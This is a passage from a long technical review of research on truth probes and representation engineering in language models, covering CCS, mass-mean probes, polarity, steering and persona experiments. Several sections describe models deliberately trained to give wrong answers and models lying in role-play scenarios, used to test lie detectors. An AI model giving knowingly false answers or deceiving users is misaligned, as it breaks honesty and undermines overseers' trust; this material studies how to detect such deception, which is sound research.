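Schouten and Bloem also replaced the CCS loss with a problem that has an exact solution. They looked for directions along which the two scores in a pair sum to nearly zero, relative to how much the scores vary. The solution doesn't depend on a random starting point, and it ranks all the directions instead of returning one. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the highest-ranked direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, while a typical CCS probe scored 55%. Nobody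 had inserted a distracting feature into COPA, so the problem isn't confined to artificial prompts.

### Removing the distraction

A word like "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so its effect should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. Laurito and colleagues suggest that it doesn't cancel because models also represent combinations, such as "this text contains both Yes and Banana". Their proposed fix, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalises each group separately. The grouping should not depend on which text is true, because each average combines one true text and one false one.

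In a toy example, suppose the first coordinate of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations is 1 when "Yes" is correct and −1 when "No" is correct. The second coordinate is 8 for texts with "Banana" and 2 for texts with "Shed".

| Added word | Correct answer | Original difference | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Yes | (1, 8) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
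| Banana | No | (−1, 8) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Shed | Yes | (1, 2) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Shed | No | (−1, 2) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) |

Ordinary normalisation subtracts the overall mean, (0, 5). The second coordinate still varies more than the first, so the top principal component separates "Banana" from "Shed". Cluster normalisation subtracts (0, 8) from the "Banana" pairs and (0, 2) from the "Shed" pairs, which leaves only the correct answer.

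On Mistral-7B, with random words added to film reviews, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of principal components from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels scored 94%, so the added words had not removed the sentiment information. In the Alice experiment, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but principal components gained only one point. Laurito and colleagues found Alice less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they could not reproduce the experiment in which her opinions are left unstated on any of the three models they tried.

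Cluster normalisation didn't make the probes less sensitive to how the prompt describes the task. On a set of true and false claims, probes based on principal components scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with one that asked for a careful professor's answers, with or without normalisation. Laurito and colleagues say their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

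### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a more direct test. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, the models accepted a sum in Bob's contexts only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers could then train a probe on easy questions that mentioned Alice and check whether it gave the right answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob.

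They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, an AUROC of 0.53, came from probes trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 came from probes trained with correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. A labelled probe on contrast pairs recovered 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. CCS and principal components each recovered 54%, for an AUROC of about 0.71. These two methods also rarely matched the model's false output, whereas labelled probes on later layers sometimes did.

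But the point of training without labels is to use questions that nobody can label. When Mallen and colleagues trained the unsupervised probes on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and principal components 36%. One likely reason is that the mixture introduced new features that the probes could learn, such as the difference between Alice and Bob. They concluded that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

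### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Some later researchers pursued the same goal without probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) accepts Farquhar and colleagues' argument that many prominent features can satisfy logical consistency rules. Its method searches for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. This matched or exceeded training on human labels across several tasks. However, the search could also settle on a feature other than truth.

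In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) used CCS to study harmful and safe statements. They checked whether the probe's score reversed when they negated a statement, and as a control they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In some models, though not all, the replacement made the scores less consistent, which suggests that the probe had been responding to negation. The check is useful, but a probe that tracks social approval could pass it just as well as one that tracks truth.

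*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 under less convenient conditions. When a prompt mentioned a professor's opinion on a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods predicted political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Prompting had the same trouble, so it isn't specific to probes. On the maths problems, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or principal components.

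Unbalanced data caused further problems. If "Yes" is the correct answer to every training question, subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations should remove much of the information about truth. CCS and principal components got significantly worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct, but surprisingly they did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong. The methods were also overconfident on questions without a factual answer, scoring political opinions about as confidently as maths solutions.

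Failures like these are easy to miss because people would use an unlabelled method where they have no answers to check it against. Canavan and colleagues' test on computer commands comes close to such a case, since malicious commands are rare in practice. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method that scored above 0.75 AUROC at telling malicious commands from safe ones was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, with no commands in its training data. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

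## Truth directions trained on labelled statements

Labels specify which property a probe should predict, but they limit its training to statements people can already check. Researchers therefore had to show that truth probes trained this way would work on other kinds of statements, and that the probes detected truth rather than something correlated with it.

### True and false sentences on six topics

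Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them true. For most topics they took facts from tables and made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe, an MLP with three hidden layers, read the activation at the end of each sentence. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

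The classifier's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% on BERT's activations. If the wording alone had been enough to tell true statements from false ones, it should have scored well there too. OPT also scored about 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly.

Azaria and Mitchell also checked for memorisation by shuffling the labels. The probe then fitted only 62.5% of its training examples, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to memorise the data completely. That conclusion is doubtful, because even a linear probe on OPT's 4,096 coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 4,097 activations. The probe probably fitted so few examples because it was trained for only five passes through the data. The results on held-out topics are better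 evidence against memorisation, because memorised facts about companies don't help the probe classify statements about animals.

### What happened when the sentences contained "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) rebuilt the probe for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage of scientific facts that the probe classified correctly at three late layers.

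| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

The training data for the last column included the original version of every negated test sentence, as well as 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy was still not much better than guessing.

A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated sentence the same label as the original, so it would get only about 18% right. The actual probes did better than that but still scored below 50%, so they had probably learned something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, which matches truth only in sentences without "not".

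Adding more negated sentences might fix this fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann argued that others would remain. On their data, a probe would do just as well if it detected sentences that are true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. Researchers can't rule out every such property with better data, because they can only label statements whose truth is clear, which excludes statements like "France is hexagonal".

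Levinstein and Herrmann also questioned whether an accurate probe would reveal what a model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. A probe could similarly turn a model's activations into accurate judgements that play no part in what the model does. They therefore adopted Harding's three criteria of information, use and misrepresentation.

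They left open the possibility that language models have beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and a model trained only to predict text may likewise benefit from tracking the truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later showed one way this could happen. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Telling the two apart helps predict what comes next, and the model developed a linear separation between them.

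### Separating truth from topic, wording and likelihood

*The Geometry of Truth* was partly a response to the failures on negation. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also wrote negated versions and joined statements with "and" or "or". For the false statements about cities, they sampled countries in proportion to how often each one appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

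Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark looked for activations that affect the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They gave Llama-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the end of the prompt. The researchers trained their probes at the end of the statement because it seemed the most likely place for the model to represent whether the whole statement was true.

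Their mass-mean probe uses the difference of means described earlier, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, in one of two formulas:

new kind of data: p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x)

same kind of data: p(x) = sigmoid(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here x is an activation with the dataset's mean subtracted, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for other features that overlap with θ, much as in the LEACE formula. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data from two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, logistic regression also finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. The mass-mean method therefore uses Σ⁻¹θ to classify statements and keeps θ as the candidate for the direction the model itself uses.

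The probes transferred well between topics in the larger models. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The main worry behind control tasks was that probes memorise words, but memorisation can't explain this result.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the second objection, that the input words might give the answer away, by training classifiers on the wording alone. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier scored 50% on negated translations, whereas the mass-mean probe had scored 96% on the 13B model and 99% on the 70B model. Probes trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" did much worse, scoring 7% on the 13B model and 55% on the 70B model. The wording classifier scored 0% on this test, presumably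 because it had learned that a high first number makes the statement true, and the 13B probe scored only slightly higher.

Marks and Tegmark were also concerned that their probes might be detecting likely text. The likelihood that Llama-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated strongly with truth for cities (0.85) and translations (0.95). For negated statements the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A probe that works on both plain and negated statements must be using something other than likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on translations but worse than guessing on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely.

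### Changing the model's true-or-false judgement

To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark again had it label statements as "TRUE" or "FALSE", this time Spanish translations. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, or subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect of the edit on false statements is

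effect = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 after the edit, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The table shows results for three sets of training data, none of which included translations.

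| Training data | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
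| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The large effects address much of the objection that models may not use the information a probe can decode. A direction learned from statements about cities changed whether the model classified translations as true or false. The mass-mean direction's advantage over logistic regression was largest on the 13B model.

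However, the mass-mean direction for likely text also had large effects, even though it was a poor guide to truth in general. Truth and likelihood are almost the same on the translation statements, so this experiment can't fully separate them. Editing negated statements would be a better test, because the two usually disagree there. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why the likelihood direction worked so well. They also accepted that they couldn't use their simple statements to distinguish truth from being commonly believed or verifiable, so Levinstein and Herrmann's broader objection still applies.

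### How polarity misleads a single direction

Training on both plain and negated statements made the probes more general, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They call a statement's polarity affirmative if it has no negation and negated if it does. In their account, an activation is approximately

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones.

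For example, let μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 2), which points from (−1, −2) to (1, 2).

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
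| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Training on all four statements fixes this because t_P cancels out in the averages, leaving (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones.

In general, a probe trained on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P, and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P. Its score is

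(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, it can't tell true negated statements from false ones, and if t_G is longer, it classifies them correctly. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three patterns in Llama-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and eventually aligned.

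In the example, the second coordinate is positive for both statements that mention France, so t_P may simply track whether the city and country belong together, which Marks and Tegmark called "close association". Truth would then depend on whether this association agrees with the polarity. This is the matching-signs pattern again, which no linear probe can work out from the two separate signals. If a linear probe handles both polarities, the model's own layers have probably already combined those signals.

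In Llama-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that two dimensions accounted for more than 60% of the variation related to truth, after averaging within each topic. Adding statements with "and" or "or" revealed no important third dimension. But after they removed both dimensions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the model also had features that tracked truth within that topic.

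Their own classifier combines t_G with a separate direction for polarity. It was no better than logistic regression on new topics (93.9% against 94.5%), but it did better on unfamiliar "and" and "or" statements (75.1% against 70.2%). The biggest difference was on role-play, for example when the model played an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. There, the new classifier distinguished lies from truthful replies with 95% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues later reported a figure of 93.8%. The first test used only 104 replies, which one author had sorted by hand after excluding ambiguous ones. It also compared only lies with truthful replies, and a model can mislead people without saying anything false.

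### Other layers, tasks and contexts

Bürger and colleagues used one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the choice of layer affected the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones.

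At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed in Llama-3-8B, each explained about 33%. In later layers t_G explained more than t_P, and the same probes transferred well to negated statements, as the formula above predicts. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property.

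They also tested statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a claim about exactly how many of five cities are in Germany. Probes could first read the truth of these statements in later layers than for simple facts, and a few extra steps were enough to make probes transfer much less well. Asking the model to assess correctness changed the direction that the probe learned, and could improve transfer between simple factual tasks. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better in larger models, so these limits may be less severe in today's best models.

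Other studies of transfer have had mixed results:

- Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found strong transfer to simple logical variations of a statement but weaker transfer to general question answering.
- Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied whether a model's own answers are correct, and found that the directions for different tasks are at right angles. A probe for one task is then of little use on another.
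- *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports much better transfer after training on more than 40 datasets. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

The last result is compatible with a single truth direction that narrow training data fails to isolate. But a probe trained on 40 datasets could also combine several narrower signals, and its accuracy wouldn't show which explanation is right.

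Truth probes also respond to what comes before a statement. This is often appropriate, since "Rex has four legs" becomes more plausible after "Rex is a dog". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that probe scores generally change with context, but often do so even when the context should make no difference. Their experiments suggest that truth directions have a causal role in how models draw inferences from earlier text. These directions may therefore track how well a statement fits the earlier text as well as whether it is true in the world.

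### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria for calling a model's internal representation belief-like. Current truth directions meet these criteria to different degrees.

- **Accuracy:** the representation should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. Truth directions do well on simple facts.
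- **Coherence:** its judgements should fit together logically. The best probes now handle negation, but 75% accuracy on "and" and "or" statements leaves a lot of room for contradictions.
- **Uniformity:** the same representation should work across subjects. It does for simple statements in larger models, but the evidence is much weaker for arithmetic, counting and question answering.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation. Marks and Tegmark's edits are good evidence of this when a model is asked to judge a statement, but less so for other tasks.

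The criteria are more useful together than separately. The uncle's nephew meets the accuracy criterion, and a CCS probe can give coherent answers about something other than truth.

Researchers can also look for beliefs without a probe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, asks a model several related questions and treats consistent answers as evidence of a belief. Larger models gave consistent answers more often. Researchers can compare a probe's results with these answers, though a model could also be consistently dishonest.

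### Can a sentence about the probe defeat it?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argued that no probe can capture truth completely, however good the model or the training data. He considered the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe labels the sentence true, it is false, and if the probe labels it false, it is true, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument follows Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences. English is expressive enough to describe a probe and its outputs.

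Scores between 0 and 1 solve the problem for some sentences, such as "This sentence is not true". If its score is x, it should also be 1 − x, so 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. If it scores 0.5 or above, it is false and should score 0, and if it scores below 0.5, it is true and should score 1.

Jansma also tested a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B on self-referring paradoxes. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary test sentences, but its scores on the paradoxes were scattered. It correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone didn't cause the scatter.

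The argument is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. It shows that every probe will make at least one mistake, on a sentence written about that probe. It doesn't depend on directions, activations or language models, and also applies to a nonlinear probe, or to a person who has to answer "true" or "false" to "You will answer 'false' to this sentence". Jansma's probe had already misclassified ordinary sentences such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

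A direction could therefore still separate true from false for every statement about cities, medicine or computer code, and a model could still use it. Jansma accepts that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases. The self-reference argument doesn't affect experiments like those on negation, arithmetic and context, which test whether the probes also work in harder cases.

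## Representation engineering: reading a concept and steering with it

Marks and Tegmark used the same direction to classify statements and to change a model's judgement of them. Representation engineering extends this idea to any concept a researcher can describe, such as honesty, risk or power. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the approach and divided it into reading, which scores a text for a concept, and control, which changes the model's behaviour. Control seems to partly answer the objection that a model may not use what a probe finds, since it shows that changing a direction can change the output. The direction may still play little part in the model's ordinary computation, when no researcher is intervening on it.

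### Extracting a reading vector

Zou and colleagues' reading method, linear artificial tomography, has three steps.

1. Write prompts that bring out the concept. For truthfulness, the prompt is "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following", then a text, then "The amount of truthfulness is". For a function, meaning something the model does, such as lying, the researcher pairs each response with two opposite instructions, for example to be honest and to be dishonest.
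2. Record activations. For a concept, this means the activation of the prompt's last token. For a function, it means the activations throughout the response, because the model has to keep performing the function as it writes.
3. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and find the top principal component of the differences. This is the reading vector, v.

If A⁺ and A⁻ are the activations under the two instructions, the differences for a function are

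dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (Aᵢ⁺ − Aᵢ⁻)

and the score of a new activation h is h·v. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

The factor (−1)ⁱ reverses every other difference. Without it, principal component analysis would remove what the differences have in common, because it normally starts by subtracting the mean. Suppose honesty always adds 4 to the first coordinate and irrelevant variation adds 1 or −1 to the second, so that the differences are (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1). Their mean is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves only the irrelevant variation. Reversing the first and third differences gives (−4, −1), (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (4, −1). The mean is now (0, 0), and the top component is the honesty direction, (1, 0).

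Zou and colleagues used some labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of the vector meant "true", though they call the method unsupervised because nobody labels the texts. For functions, the two instructions serve as labels. Accuracy also depends partly on the prompt. On a test of which of two scenarios is better for the person in it, accuracy fell sharply when they left out the question about the concept. At the last token of that question, the model is about to output its judgement, so the vector may partly reflect an answer that the prompt asked for.

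### Truthfulness and honesty

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the standard multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues compared this method with asking the model how truthful each option was, and with scoring each option using a reading vector. The table gives the percentage correct for three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. The ranges cover reading vectors from three sets of examples, the smallest of which had five examples.

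| Model | Standard test | Asked about truthfulness | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The three sets gave similar results, so the vectors were probably not picking up a quirk of one dataset. Zou and colleagues went further and concluded that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that differ from its internal concept of truth.

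That doesn't follow, because the standard test measures which answer is most likely as text, and a popular misconception can be very likely text. Asking the 70B model about truthfulness closed 29 points of the gap, leaving 7 to 11 points between its stated judgements and the reading vector. *Cognitive Dissonance*, which compared probes with models' own answers, found no notable group of examples on which a model seemed to be trying to deceive. The probes often did better only because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, and combining probes with the models' answers sometimes improved accuracy further.

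To find a vector for honesty, Zou and colleagues paired true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection with instructions to be honest or dishonest. Using the resulting vector, they could identify which instruction the model had received in more than 90% of held-out examples. But the instruction is part of the input, so this accuracy could come from a trace of the prompt and have little to do with honesty.

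A better test leaves the instruction out. In one scenario, the model played a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade. It first truthfully reported a D−. Given a stronger incentive to lie, it falsely reported a B+, and the detector built from the honesty vector responded more strongly. But the detector also flagged the words "say that I did better" in the truthful answer, which were part of an explanation of why the model shouldn't lie. So the vector partly tracks talk about lying. A few scenarios like this can't show how often the detector gives false alarms.

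### Applying the vector

Zou and colleagues used three operations to change an activation h. One removes the direction, using the same projection as amnesic probing. The other two, with c setting the strength, are

add or subtract: h′ = h ± c v

amplify: h′ = h + c × sign(h·v) v

Amplifying pushes an activation further towards whichever side it is already on.

The vector v can be a reading vector, which is the same for every text, or a contrast vector, which is computed separately for each text. To compute a contrast vector, the model runs on the text with "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", and one set of activations is subtracted from the other. This takes more than three times as much computing. A third method avoids the extra computing by fine-tuning small add-on matrices until the model produces the shifted activations by itself.

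Adding a reading vector raised the 13B model's score on the standard TruthfulQA test from 35.9% to 42.4%. The fine-tuned version reached 47.5%, and the contrast vector reached 54.0%. Prompting the model to be more truthful had not helped. Adding the reading vector to the 7B model raised its score by only 3 points, although reading vectors used as classifiers had scored at least 24 points above the standard test. The comparison is rough because these vectors came from different examples, but it shows that reading a concept well doesn't guarantee much control over it.

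### Four grades of evidence

Zou and colleagues were aware of this, and proposed four kinds of experiment for judging a direction.

| Experiment | What the researcher does | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from new activations | The activations carry the information |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the direction | The direction can affect behaviour |
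| Termination | Removes the direction | The model needs it for the task |
| Recovery | Removes the concept, then restores only this direction | The direction is sufficient |

Ordinary probing tests only for correlation, which corresponds to Harding's information criterion. Her use criterion is closest to the termination experiment, and none of the four experiments directly tests her misrepresentation criterion. Zou and colleagues mostly ran correlation and manipulation experiments.

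They did run the first three on one concept, how good or bad a situation is for someone, using Llama-2-Chat-13B. For manipulation, they cut 250 descriptions off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. They then used a separate sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive.

Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all, which fits the earlier tense example. A vector made from a difference between prompts predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. This result is more awkward for representation engineering because the vector passed the manipulation test but failed the termination test. The difference between class means did best overall.

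### Choosing attention heads with probes

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used probes to choose which attention heads to steer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, and each has its own output vector.

They turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, labelled true or false, and trained a linear probe on each head of LLaMA-7B. Many heads gave results no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs at every token the model wrote:

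x′ = x + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α is the steering strength, set to 15.

A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by always replying "I have no comment", so the main measure multiplies the truthfulness score by a score for how informative the answers are. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

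| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

These are large gains from a small edit, but steering also made answers less informative. Vicuna's informativeness, calculated by dividing the first measure by the second, fell from about 93% to 84%. With stronger steering, models declined to comment more often. On LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5, better than steering, and doing both scored 51.4. Multiple-choice accuracy improved much less than the written answers did. If steering had simply made the model rely on its own knowledge of the truth, both should probably have improved.

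Li and colleagues also compared steering directions on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength for each. The baseline score was 30.5. Random directions raised it to 31.2, the CCS direction to 33.4, the probe's own weights to 34.8 and the difference of means to 42.3. Random directions helped so little that simply disturbing these heads is unlikely to make the answers more truthful. The choice of heads also mattered, since steering all of them raised the score to only 35.4.

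The same vectors raised accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaMA has a model of real-world truths that its answers don't always reflect, because the probes were about 40 points more accurate than the written answers. Part of that gap exists because classifying a given answer is easier than writing a correct one.

### Does steering show that the model uses the direction?

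Researchers often treat successful steering as proof that the model uses the representation being manipulated. For example, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), describes experiments that manipulate concept representations as "confirming that the network uses them for decision-making".

A small example shows the problem with this. Suppose a model answers "true" when the score s = h₁ + 0.2 h₂ is positive. For true statements, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, and for false ones they are −2 and −1. A probe can tell true statements from false ones perfectly using h₂ alone.

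| Edit | Score for true statements | Score for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Remove h₂ | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Add 2 to h₂ | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Add 15 to h₂ | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Removing h₂ changes no answers, and neither does shifting it by 2, its usual difference between false and true statements. Adding 15 makes the model label every statement true. So the later computation does respond to h₂, but without intervention h₂ doesn't determine any of the model's answers.

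With equal numbers of true and false statements, h₂ has a standard deviation of 1, so the last edit is as large, relative to normal variation, as Li and colleagues' setting of 15. Li and colleagues edited only 48 heads, so they may have changed the model's overall activations less than one would expect from that setting. Marks and Tegmark's edits are still better evidence of use because they are scaled to the usual difference between false and true statements.

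Random directions are only a partial control for this problem, because a random direction in a large space usually misses almost everything the later layers respond to. Outperforming one shows that the chosen direction matters more than an arbitrary one, but the model could still rely mainly on something else.

Removal can mislead in the opposite way. If a model stores the same information in two places, removing either copy may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Zou and colleagues' prompt-difference vector could be a case of this, or it could be like h₂. A more informative experiment is to change the input so that both the probe's score and the model's answers change, then block the probe's direction and measure how much of the change in the answers disappears.

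### A scholar from 1500

In November 2026, Ghosh ran this kind of experiment in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. When models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families played a European scholar living in 1500, they said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also moved towards "true" on these statements, as expected if the persona changes the answers by changing what the model represents as true.

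Ghosh then removed the truth directions, which reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. If the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in its effect would lower that share to about 57%. A second probe was trained at the position where the model gives its answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. So a probe's scores can correlate strongly with a model's answers even when most of the influence on those answers comes through something the probe doesn't capture.

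The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh induced the persona by light fine-tuning. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. The study used only linear probes, so the model may carry the same information in a nonlinear form. Or later layers may restore what the edit removed, as they did in Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT. The study doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark, whose models judged statements without playing a character, because a truth direction could matter for that task and go mostly unused in role-play.

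*When role playing do models believe what they say* measured how far a persona shifts a truth probe's scores. It compared falsehoods that a historical character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The probes scored the believed falsehoods as less false, but still classified them as false overall. A real shift in a probe's score therefore doesn't have to mean that the model now represents the claim as true. In models trained on harmful advice, by contrast, false claims moved substantially towards the "true" side.

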